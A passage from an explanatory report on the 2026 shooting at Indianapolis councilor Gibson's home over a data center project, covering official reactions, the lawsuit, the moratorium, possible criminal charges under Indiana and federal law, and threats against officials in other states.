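Gibson's written statement was mostly about his family and neighbors. He wrote that the attack had "endangered my child and disrupted the safety of our entire neighborhood," and he prayed for those responsible to be held accountable. He also wrote, "This will not deter me," referring to serving his district. He did not defend the data center or name Metrobloks, and he mentioned data centers only when he quoted the note.

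Gibson was more direct that evening, when he attended the council's monthly meeting and talked to reporters with other councilors around him. "I believe I made the right decision," he said of his support for the project, which he thought would take the site "from blight to opportunity." He said he was "coming to work every day."

Much of what Gibson said was religious. He thanked Jesus that he was still alive, and Indy Politics quoted him as saying, "My faith calls me to forgive." He had asked for justice in writing earlier that day, so he probably meant personal forgiveness, not that police should drop the case.

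Gibson said it was fine to disagree and to express ideas but "never okay to threaten somebody with violence," and WIBC reported that he asked people who disagreed with him to at least be cordial. In the published remarks, he did not blame the project's opponents as a group. Five days earlier, according to CBS News, the crowd at the commission's hearing had booed him when he stepped up to speak.

Gibson later told NBC News that the project was a "done deal," according to an undated post by the network that the website Gondola reproduces. If he said this before May 4, the council had not yet voted and he was making a forecast, though a safe one because he had already ruled out a call-down. He used the same words to WRTV at about the time residents went to court, when the company's tax abatement was also still under negotiation.

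### Statements by officials, the developer and opponents

Council President Maggie Lewis condemned the shooting and, in a statement that WRTV printed in full, urged anyone with information to cooperate with investigators. Police had also asked for tips, but no other politician's published statement did. Lewis also committed the council to ensuring that public servants could work "free from fear, harassment, or harm," but did not say how. At the meeting, according to Weddle, she apologized to Gibson for what had happened and told him, "Let us know whatever you need."

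In calling the shooting an "act of intimidation," Lewis assumed that the shooter wanted to punish or influence Gibson because of his public role. She seems to have inferred this from the note, as she referred to gunfire "paired with a threatening message." She cautiously described the gunfire as "reported," although officers had found evidence of gunshots at the house that morning.

The council's Republican caucus said it hoped IMPD would "swiftly" bring the perpetrator to justice, The Indiana Lawyer reported. Its leader, Brian Mowery, was blunter at the meeting and the most definite about the motive. He said that shooting up someone's house "because of this" was unacceptable, added, "This isn't the Wild West," and advised frustrated residents to use the ballot box. Mowery was supporting a Democrat, but the Metrobloks dispute had never been mainly between the parties, and several of the project's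 critics on the council were also Democrats.

Mayor Joe Hogsett posted a statement on X, which The Washington Times (2026) printed most fully. He said violence was never the answer "no matter our differences" and that families should feel safe at home. He also said the city was "dedicating all available resources" to bringing those responsible to justice. IMPD answers to the mayor, so he could act on this promise, but he gave no number of officers and announced no reward. He did not mention data centers or the note.

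Metrobloks said it was "shocked and deeply saddened" and relieved that nobody was physically hurt. According to Sarnoff, the company accepted that public projects can lead to strong opinions but said debate had to remain "grounded in respect, safety, and the rule of law." The published part of the statement does not mention any change to the project.

Protect Martindale-Brightwood denied any connection to the note and said it would not "allow violence to define this movement." The group repeated its objections to the project, including the environmental impact and residents' lack of a voice, and said it would pursue them through dialogue and "lawful action."

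There is very little evidence of any statement from the police union or state officials. The only mention of a union response is in Indy Daily Brief's *Indy data centers and econ/housing pressures* (2026), an automated news summary from April 8. It says the "FOP," presumably the Fraternal Order of Police, called for legislative action, but it does not quote the union or explain what it wanted. This claim is best treated as unconfirmed, because automated summaries can merge unrelated stories and the local newsrooms that collected reactions on April 6 and 7 did not report it. The same summary mentions Governor Mike Braun only in connection with utility bills.

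### Security for councilors

A spokesperson told WRTV that the council had asked for additional security at its April 6 meeting. Indy Politics described a visible police presence, and WIBC wrote that councilors were on high alert. The Metrobloks rezoning was not on that night's agenda.

Council spokesperson Sara Hindi told Axios that there would probably be extra security at that week's committee meetings too. Individual councilors had not asked for extra protection for themselves, but she spoke within the first day or so, when they had had little time to consider it.

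The published record supports only a short-term increase in security at meetings. Guards at the City-County Building could not have helped during the shooting, which happened at a councilor's home. No newsroom reported a lasting change, such as regular patrols past councilors' homes, cameras paid for by the city or new rules for public meetings. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such change was made, because officials often keep security arrangements private.

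### The lawsuit and the council's vote

On May 1, a month after the commission approved the data center, five people who live in or own homes near the site and the Hoosier Environmental Council, a statewide group, asked Marion Superior Court to review the decision. The Indiana Lawyer's *Martindale-Brightwood residents cite environmental concerns in suit against data center plan* reports that they accused the commission of failing to consider environmental justice, the principle that poor and minority neighborhoods should not carry an unfair share of pollution. They also argued that the data center conflicts with a city-certified quality-of-life plan for the neighborhood.

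The petitioners also made a more technical argument. According to Mirror Indy (2026), they claimed that the commission had misapplied the standards for variances, which are exceptions to the zoning rules, and that Metrobloks had not adequately studied the project's traffic, water use, utility use and environmental effects. Mirror Indy described the case as a challenge to the variances, while The Indiana Lawyer described it as a challenge to the rezoning. The difference could matter because losing only the variances might force Metrobloks to redesign the buildings without taking away its right to put a data center there.

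Cierra Johnson, president of One Voice Martindale Brightwood and a member of the coalition, told Mirror Indy that residents felt "sidelined" and that the outcome "may have been predetermined." She wanted the site used for something else or, failing that, an investment in the neighborhood that residents could enforce. Gibson had promised to work for something similar after the commission's vote.

Her suspicion had some basis. Hogsett's office maintained that the administration stays out of zoning matters, but Indianapolis Economic Development Inc., a nonprofit that his administration set up to attract jobs, had sent the commissioners a letter asking them to approve the project. The letter shows that a body close to the administration wanted the data center, but not that the mayor directed the commissioners' votes.

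The Indiana Lawyer cited a case in Prince William County, Virginia, as a precedent. A judge there sided with residents over a huge data center project because officials had not given proper notice of a vote, and the case was awaiting consideration by the state's supreme court. That precedent is of limited help to the Indianapolis petitioners, whose reported claims concern the commission's standards and the company's studies, not notice. Their lawyer, Arie Lipinski, also represents residents suing over a much larger data center that the Seattle company Sabey plans for the southwest side. Lawyers for Metrobloks did not comment on the petitioners' claims, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled on them.

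The council approved the Metrobloks rezoning on May 4, three days after the petition. Before the vote, Councilor Jesse Brown, a Democrat from another district, tried to take the rezoning off the agenda so that the council would have to hold a public hearing, but only Gibson could make that request. Neither WFYI nor Indy Politics gave a vote count. "There's no correct answer that will make everyone happy," Brown said afterward, and asked why the council would not at least hold a hearing.

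WFYI's report on the vote mentioned the shooting only as background, and the timing does not suggest that the attack changed the outcome. Gibson had announced before April 6 that he would not call the project down, and on April 7 Axios expected the final vote in May. No councilor is on record as saying that the shooting made them less willing to oppose Gibson, though some may have felt that way, and Brown still opposed him.

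### The clergy's campaign

The Black Church Coalition, a group of local clergy that had organized against the data center, shifted its focus to the project's incentives and the politicians who supported it. About two dozen members held a press conference on a Thursday. This was apparently in May, since WRTV's *Black Church Coalition demands halt to incentives for data centers* mentions the request for judicial review. The members wanted the city to refuse Metrobloks any incentives, and they still thought opponents might stop the project altogether.

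The tax abatement was still in dispute, and Gibson told WRTV that he was taking part in the negotiations. Metrobloks had tied most of its possible community spending to the size of the abatement, so refusing the tax break might cost Martindale-Brightwood that money. Pastor Fitz Lyons Jr. said the possible $20 million would "break down to little for this community" and asked about jobs and places to buy food.

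The clergy directed most of their criticism at Hogsett, and all five speakers addressed him. Coalition leaders said they had contacted his office at least three times without getting a meeting. Pastor Regan Robinson warned that closing the mayor's office to them would "eliminate your access to our congregations come campaign season." Hogsett was considering another run, and the coalition expected data centers to be a defining issue in the race. Hogsett's spokesperson declined to comment, citing the pending litigation.

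WRTV's article does not mention the shooting. The pastors threatened to withhold access and support at election time, the kind of pressure Mowery had recommended on April 6.

### The pause on new data centers

On the night it approved Metrobloks, the council also passed a resolution, introduced by Brown, asking for a halt to other data centers. The vote was unanimous, according to Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026), so Gibson did not vote against it. Despite the headline, the resolution only recommended a moratorium to the Metropolitan Development Commission, to last until the city adopted special standards for data centers.

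The Department of Metropolitan Development, the city's planning agency, had already drafted such standards. Every new data center would need a full rezoning and a public hearing, and its main building would have to stand at least 200 feet from homes, schools and churches. The draft also capped noise at 65 decibels at the property line, while Metrobloks' own study had used 55 decibels at residential lots. Community groups thought the draft was too weak, and Brown's resolution cited "intense criticism and disapproval."

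*Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (Hedrick, 2026) reports that in early July the commission approved the new rules but rejected calls for a moratorium. Within 90 days of receiving the rules, the council could adopt, reject or amend them with the votes of three-fifths of its full membership, or 15 of 25 councilors. Lewis proposed an amendment that would turn the request from May into a binding measure by stopping approvals of new data centers through December 31, 2027.

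The council's Metropolitan and Economic Development Committee voted 10 to 3 on July 13 to back her amendment, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Two of the Republicans, Michael-Paul Hart and Derek Cahill, objected that the amendment did not define a data center precisely. Hogsett announced his support on social media during the hearing. His office had refused to take a position on the Metrobloks petition, but that does not strictly conflict with supporting a general rule.

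Brown worried that developers would rush to file applications before the full council voted. On July 14 he published an open letter asking the commission to impose a moratorium the next day. City planning officials replied by asking for the legal basis of his claims. The commission did not take up the moratorium, and on July 15 it voted 6 to 1 to let the Georgia company DC Blox build a data center campus on the east side. The council had no say in the decision because DC Blox had asked for a variance, not a rezoning.

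The full council advanced the moratorium on August 10 (Weddle, 2026, *Indy council advances pause on data centers*). The commission gave final approval on August 19. The city cannot approve new data center developments through 2027 (Cassel, 2026, *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County*). The pause did not affect Metrobloks or DC Blox, which already had approval.

The coverage links the moratorium to residents' opposition rather than to the shooting, although the city had temporarily done part of what the note demanded. Lewis's announcement followed months of protests at city meetings and calls from residents for a pause, according to *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium* (Anderson, 2026). On the day of the committee vote, an organizer from the Citizens Action Coalition, an advocacy group, addressed a crowd outside the City-County Building. Lewis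 wanted time to study power use, infrastructure and the effects on the environment and neighborhoods.

Before the shooting, the six Democrats also wanted to wait for better rules, as their February request to Metrobloks shows. Brown told reporters in July that the moratorium should have come sooner and mentioned Google's 2025 withdrawal from Franklin Township. Any influence the attack had would have been on councilors who were already moving toward a pause.

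### Tax breaks and the 2027 elections

The fight over incentives reached another project in the fall. DC Blox wanted about $113 million in tax abatements for its $1.8 billion campus near Irvington. *Committee recommends no tax break for controversial Indianapolis data center* (Weddle, 2026) reports that a council committee recommended against them on November 9. The clergy had wanted the same kind of refusal for Metrobloks, a different company with a much smaller development. It is unclear whether Metrobloks got its own abatement.

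Indianapolis will elect a mayor and all 25 councilors in November 2027. Indy Politics pointed out that the moratorium expires less than two months later, so councilors can run for reelection without first having to lift or extend it. The expiration date could have appealed to councilors who wanted to avoid a difficult vote, although nobody gave that as a reason.

Andrea Hunley, a departing Democratic state senator who is running for mayor, spoke at the October 2025 rally against the Metrobloks project, according to Cassel (2026) in *Here's where Indiana candidates stand on data centers before Election Day*. The article also reports that most Indiana voters oppose data centers but few call them their top concern, which is a reason to doubt the clergy's claim that data centers will define the race. But statewide opinion is an imperfect guide to a city election, and a worse one to a council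 race in a district where residents have organized against a particular site.

Data centers were already fueling campaigns against sitting councilors by December 4, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). In April, Black Church Coalition organizers had warned Gibson and other councilors who appeared to go against their constituents on data centers to expect a fight at election time. The month alone does not show whether the warning came before or after the shooting. Gibson ran unopposed in 2023.

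## Suspects, arrests and possible charges up to December 2026

By early December 2026, eight months after the shooting, no suspect, arrest or charge had become public. The state charges that best fit the reported facts are criminal recklessness and intimidation, each with a maximum of six years in prison. Attempted murder carries up to 40 years, but prosecutors would have to prove that the shooter meant to kill someone behind a closed door.

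### The status of the case

An undated Moneywise article is the last source to state explicitly that police had made no arrest, "as of Thursday morning." That Thursday was probably April 9, the first after the shooting.

Later coverage offers only indirect evidence of whether anyone was arrested. Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a Newsweek story from June 19, discusses the Gibson shooting alongside two other cases. Police arrested five people over an alleged plot to attack a sports event at the White House, and the article names the man accused of the April 10 firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It names no suspect in the Gibson shooting. A reporter collecting such incidents would probably have mentioned an arrest, but the article wrongly says Gibson voted for the data center, so Newsweek may not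 have looked at his case closely.

IMPD may still be actively investigating the case despite the lack of news, since police rarely issue updates when they have nothing new to report. Detectives may also suspect someone without having enough evidence for a charge, and prosecutors sometimes keep charges sealed until after an arrest.

### State charges, sentences and time limits

Indiana divides felonies other than murder into six levels, and Level 1 is the most serious. Each level has a sentencing range and an advisory sentence that judges can use as a starting point.

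| Charge | What prosecutors would have to prove | Level | Prison term | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal recklessness (Indiana Code 35-42-2-2) | The shooter at least recklessly created a substantial risk of bodily injury by shooting a firearm into an inhabited dwelling | 5 | 1 to 6 years, advisory 3 | 5 years |
| Intimidation (35-45-2-1) | The shooter communicated a threat, with an intent that the law lists, while drawing or using a deadly weapon | 5 | 1 to 6 years, advisory 3 | 5 years |
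| Attempted murder (35-41-5-1 and 35-42-1-1) | The shooter took a substantial step toward killing someone and specifically intended to kill | 1 | 20 to 40 years, advisory 30 | None |

If someone were convicted of both Level 5 felonies, Indiana would generally cap the combined prison term at seven years, as long as the crimes formed a single episode and none was more serious than a Level 5 felony. The cap does not cover attempted murder, which the law counts as a crime of violence. A prior record could add time to any of these sentences. Indiana's main firearm enhancement, which adds 5 to 20 years, probably would not apply, because for offenses like these it requires a death or serious injury.

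Prosecutors therefore have until April 2031 to charge either Level 5 felony. This period does not run while a suspect lives outside Indiana or hides from the authorities. Indiana also allows an extra year for a Level 5 felony when DNA analysis first yields enough evidence to charge someone, which could matter if a laboratory matched a profile from the note or its bag. The deadline for misdemeanor versions of the charges is April 2028.

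### Criminal recklessness

This charge is the easiest to fit to the facts because it doesn't require a motive or intent to hurt anyone, only that the shooter consciously and unjustifiably disregarded the danger. Firing many rounds at the front door of a house shortly before 1 a.m., when people are usually at home, would be strong evidence of that. Gibson and his son were inside, so the house was clearly inhabited.

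A defense lawyer might argue that the shots were not fired "into" the house, because no published account establishes that a bullet passed through the front door. Prosecutors could reply that the door is part of the dwelling, so a bullet that lodged in the wood still went into the house. If a court rejected that reply, the shooter would still have created a risk of injury while armed with a deadly weapon, which is a Level 6 felony with a sentence of six months to two and a half years.

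### Shots at a closed door and intent to kill

In Spradlin v. State (1991), the Indiana Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove a specific intent to kill in attempted murder cases, so knowing that someone might die is not enough. A shooter who wanted to frighten Gibson, and didn't care whether a bullet hit him, would not be guilty of attempted murder.

Jurors can infer that intent from conduct. The same court accepted in Henley v. State (2008) that firing a gun in the direction of a person is substantial evidence of an intent to kill. About 13 shots at a home would help a prosecutor argue that the shooter intended to kill, because one or two would have been enough for a warning and a resident might have been standing at the front door.

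But nothing published suggests that the shooter saw or heard anyone behind the door. Gibson has not described a knock or a voice, and at that hour a shooter would expect everyone in the house to be in bed. Someone determined to kill him could have rung the bell and waited, or fired at a bedroom window. By Gibson's account in Moneywise, he didn't turn on any lights after the bangs, so the shooter probably left without any sign of having hit someone, although anyone afraid of being caught would have left quickly anyway.

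The note is also slight evidence against an intent to kill. A message left for Gibson makes most sense if the writer expected him to read it and change his behavior. It may have been meant to explain a killing to the public, though leaving it under a doormat would be a poor way to do that.

Attempted murder would be hard to prove on the published facts. Unpublished evidence could change this, such as a text message about killing Gibson or bullet paths that led toward an occupied room. To add a second count for trying to kill the boy, prosecutors would need to show that the shooter meant to kill him too, and it is unclear whether the shooter knew he was there.

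### The note as a threat

Indiana defines a threat as an expression, "by words or action," of an intention to do certain things, including injuring someone, damaging property or committing a crime. The note's words, "No Data Centers," are a political slogan that expresses no such intention by itself, and the First Amendment would protect someone who only left the note on a councilor's doorstep. The gunfire makes the slogan a threat, because together they suggest that Gibson will face more violence if data centers go ahead.

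The charge therefore depends on connecting the shots to the note. If someone else fired, the person who left the note may have committed no crime, and prosecutors would need other evidence of what the shooter wanted to communicate. If the same person did both, the use of a gun would raise the offense to a Level 5 felony. Without the gun, a threat over someone's occupation would be a Level 6 felony, and Gibson's work as a councilor would probably count as an occupation.

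Prosecutors would also have to show what the threat was for. One form of intimidation aims to make a person act against their will. Another aims to put a person in fear of retaliation for a "prior lawful act." Gibson's case could fit either:

- **The past acts:** Gibson had written a letter for the Metrobloks project, spoken for it on April 1 and announced that he would not call it down. All of this was lawful, and the shooting followed the commission's vote by only five days.
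- **The coming vote:** The council had not yet approved the rezoning. Gibson had a vote, and until May 4 he could have changed his mind about the call-down.

The timing supports the first reading, but the words support the second a little better, since "No Data Centers" is closer to a demand than to a complaint about something Gibson had done. The shooter may well have meant both, and the law does not require the threat to fit only one reading. In Roar v. State (2016), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld a conviction in which a threat about future conduct also served as retaliation for a past act. A newer part of the statute covers anyone who intends a victim to fear that a threat of injury or another crime will be carried out. Prosecutors using that part might not need to connect the threat to a particular vote.

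If the note was a decoy, the shooter might still have wanted to frighten Gibson, but a case that relied on his support for Metrobloks as the motive would fail.

### Federal charges

A federal charge is possible, but none clearly fits the published facts. The main federal law on threats against officials protects federal officials and their families, but Gibson holds a local office. The federal laws on threatening messages mostly cover those sent by mail or across state lines, for example by phone or online, rather than a note left by hand at the door.

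The most plausible federal charge, illegal gun possession, would depend on who the shooter was. Federal law bars people with felony convictions, among others, from possessing guns, and violations carry a maximum sentence of 15 years. Prosecutors would not need to prove a motive, but they would need to show that the gun or its ammunition had crossed a state line at some point, which is often simple because manufacturers ship both nationwide.

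If the shooter came from another state to frighten Gibson, prosecutors could consider the federal stalking law, which covers interstate travel with intent to harass or intimidate. The maximum sentence is normally five years, or ten if the offender used a dangerous weapon. Threats sent online before or after the shooting could support another charge. The general federal time limit for filing charges is five years, so prosecutors would also have until April 2031 to file these.

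The federal definition of domestic terrorism includes dangerous crimes that appear intended to influence government policy by intimidation. The shooting would arguably meet that definition if the shooter left the note and meant it. But the definition doesn't create a separate offense, so prosecutors would still need one of the other charges.

### The shooting of Judge Steven Meyer

Less than three months before the shooting at Gibson's home, a gunman fired through another Indiana official's front door, and police made arrests within days. The January 18, 2026, attack wounded Judge Steven Meyer of Tippecanoe County and his wife, Kimberly, at their home in Lafayette, northwest of Indianapolis. Prosecutors alleged that members of a motorcycle club and a street gang had tried to kill the judge to derail a domestic abuse trial, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutors charge five people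 in connection with the shooting*.

The evidence of intent is stronger in the case of Judge Meyer because the gunman knew someone was behind the door. According to court documents that The Indiana Citizen summarized, a masked man told Meyer through the door that he was looking for a dog. Meyer answered that he did not have it, and the man then shot twice through the door. No published evidence shows that the shooter at Gibson's house knew anyone was behind the door.

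Police arrested five people. Good Morning America reported that prosecutors charged three of them with attempted murder and conspiracy to commit murder. The other two allegedly helped obstruct the investigation, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *5 charged in shooting of Indiana judge, wife*. WRTV also lists intimidation among the charges in the case. Under Indiana law, a threat against a judge is a Level 5 felony even without a weapon, but councilors don't have that protection.

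Investigators had several advantages in Lafayette. One of the accused was due to stand trial before Meyer two days after the shooting, which gave detectives an obvious lead. The charges in that trial were intimidation, criminal recklessness and domestic battery, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Shooting of Tippecanoe County judge was gang-related hit, authorities say*. Someone had also sent a fake food delivery to the Meyers' home on January 16, and a tip from a restaurant helped investigators follow it up.

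ABA Journal's *Plot to kill Indiana judge thickens* reports that investigators found video of the alleged gunman and matched his DNA to a discarded mask and clothing. The FBI, U.S. marshals and police from three states worked on the case.

As far as the public record shows, the Gibson investigation started with fewer leads than the Lafayette one. Police arrived about eight hours after the shots, and nobody has described seeing the shooter. The note points to a motive that many people share, whereas the Lafayette investigators had a defendant with a trial date. The Gibson shooter may also have acted alone, and a crime involving several people gives more chances for someone to talk or make a mistake.

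### A killing solved after ten months

The eight months without a reported arrest in the Gibson case look less unusual compared with an Indianapolis homicide. *Arrest Made Nearly a Year After West Side Indy Shooting* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a man was fatally shot on the near west side on October 12, 2025, and that IMPD announced an arrest by homicide detectives and its Violent Crimes Unit on August 10, 2026, about ten months later. The Gibson case will not reach the ten-month mark until early February 2027.

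Some other cases took longer to charge, and others took less time. The killing near the state fairgrounds took 19 months, but one of the other murder cases charged in the same 24 hours dated only from July, according to WIBC.

Police moved faster in another shooting from the same month as the attack on Gibson's home. On April 19, a man with gunshot wounds walked into an emergency room, and police traced the shooting to the near north side. By June 12 they had arrested three men, including the wounded man, on weapons and attempted murder charges, according to *Shooting Victim Among 3 Arrested in Indianapolis Gunfire Investigation* (McDaniel, 2026). From the start of that investigation, police could question someone who had been at the scene. Gibson was also present when his home was attacked, but he did not report seeing anyone.

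These comparisons show only that a late arrest is possible, since all of them are solved cases in which someone was shot. The political background and the FBI's help may have given Gibson's case more attention than most shootings without injuries get.

### Threats to officials elsewhere in August

While no suspect had been publicly identified in the Indianapolis case, officials in other states reported threats over data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* cites an NBC News finding from August 21 that officials were threatened whichever way they voted. Local reports from that month support this, although they often don't make clear who was threatening whom, or why.

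| Place | What officials had done | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall, Michigan | Passed a one-year pause on August 3 | Reported death threats against council members |
| Salix, Iowa | Scheduled a vote on a one-year pause for August 12 | Threatening posts; the meeting was postponed |
| Marietta, Georgia | Approved a data center, 5 to 2, on August 12 | Threatening comments on social media |
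| Emporia, Kansas | Held hearings on a proposed data center | Death threats; two meetings moved online |

The Marshall case is the most surprising, because the council had given opponents much of what they wanted. Police told officials on August 13 that they considered the threats credible, according to *Death threats to Marshall city council members over data centers* (Briscoe, 2026). The council had described the pause as time to write stronger rules and did not intend to end the project. The threats might have come from an opponent who wanted the council to go further, or from a supporter who thought it had gone too far.

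Police in Marshall, Michigan, soon decided against charging a resident over threats. *Marshall Police say no charges will be filed in threats* (Briscoe, 2026) reported on August 17 that the evidence did not meet the legal criteria for a crime. Police also concluded that the resident posed no active danger, and the anonymous informant agreed. Tom's Hardware still called the investigation ongoing on August 23, which was out of date. Michigan's law differs from Indiana's, but the case shows how hard it can be to prosecute words alone. The shooter at Gibson's house could not defend against a charge of criminal recklessness by claiming to have only used words.

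In Salix, a town of about 300 people, the threats delayed a vote on a proposed pause that many data center opponents supported. Facebook posts put the city government "in the crosshairs," and the mayor said they called for deaths, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Northwest Iowa community postpones city council meeting after threats* (2026). The county sheriff was investigating. The Salix Guardian Alliance, a local group with concerns about the project, condemned the threats and complained that one person had halted the process for everyone. When the council met on August 20, it rejected the pause 3 to 2.

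The Marietta threats fit the more familiar pattern of anger after an approval, but WSB-TV (2026) noted that it was unclear whether they targeted the whole council or only the five members who voted yes.

Emporia's leaders had not made a final decision on the proposed data center when they moved their August 5 and 19 meetings online and dropped public comment. According to 404 Media's *City That Arrested Person for Clapping at Data Center Meeting* (2026), the mayor said the threats did not really seem to come from locals. At the August 5 meeting, the commissioners voted unanimously to ask a judge whether residents could put a data center ban on the ballot. A resident whom police had arrested for clapping at a July meeting accepted the move online but objected to losing public comment.

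Threats of this kind were a small part of the opposition to data centers. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) examined posts from July 2025 to July 2026, mostly on X and Reddit, and found hundreds with threatening language. Most direct threats of violence concerned infrastructure, and only a small minority of posts threatened council members, planning commissions or companies. Overall discussion of data centers rose sharply in April 2026 and stayed higher. The Soufan Center said events largely drove this pattern but did not single out the Gibson shooting as the cause.

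Local officials may also be easier to reach than executives. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, told Newsweek that violence moves toward softer targets as companies improve their security. Council members often have public home addresses and no guards. The attack on Altman's home, four days after the one on Gibson's, suggests that executives were still targets.

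None of these reports connects the August threats to the person who shot at Gibson's house. On September 23, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported that officials were still facing threats and that police were arresting residents at public meetings.
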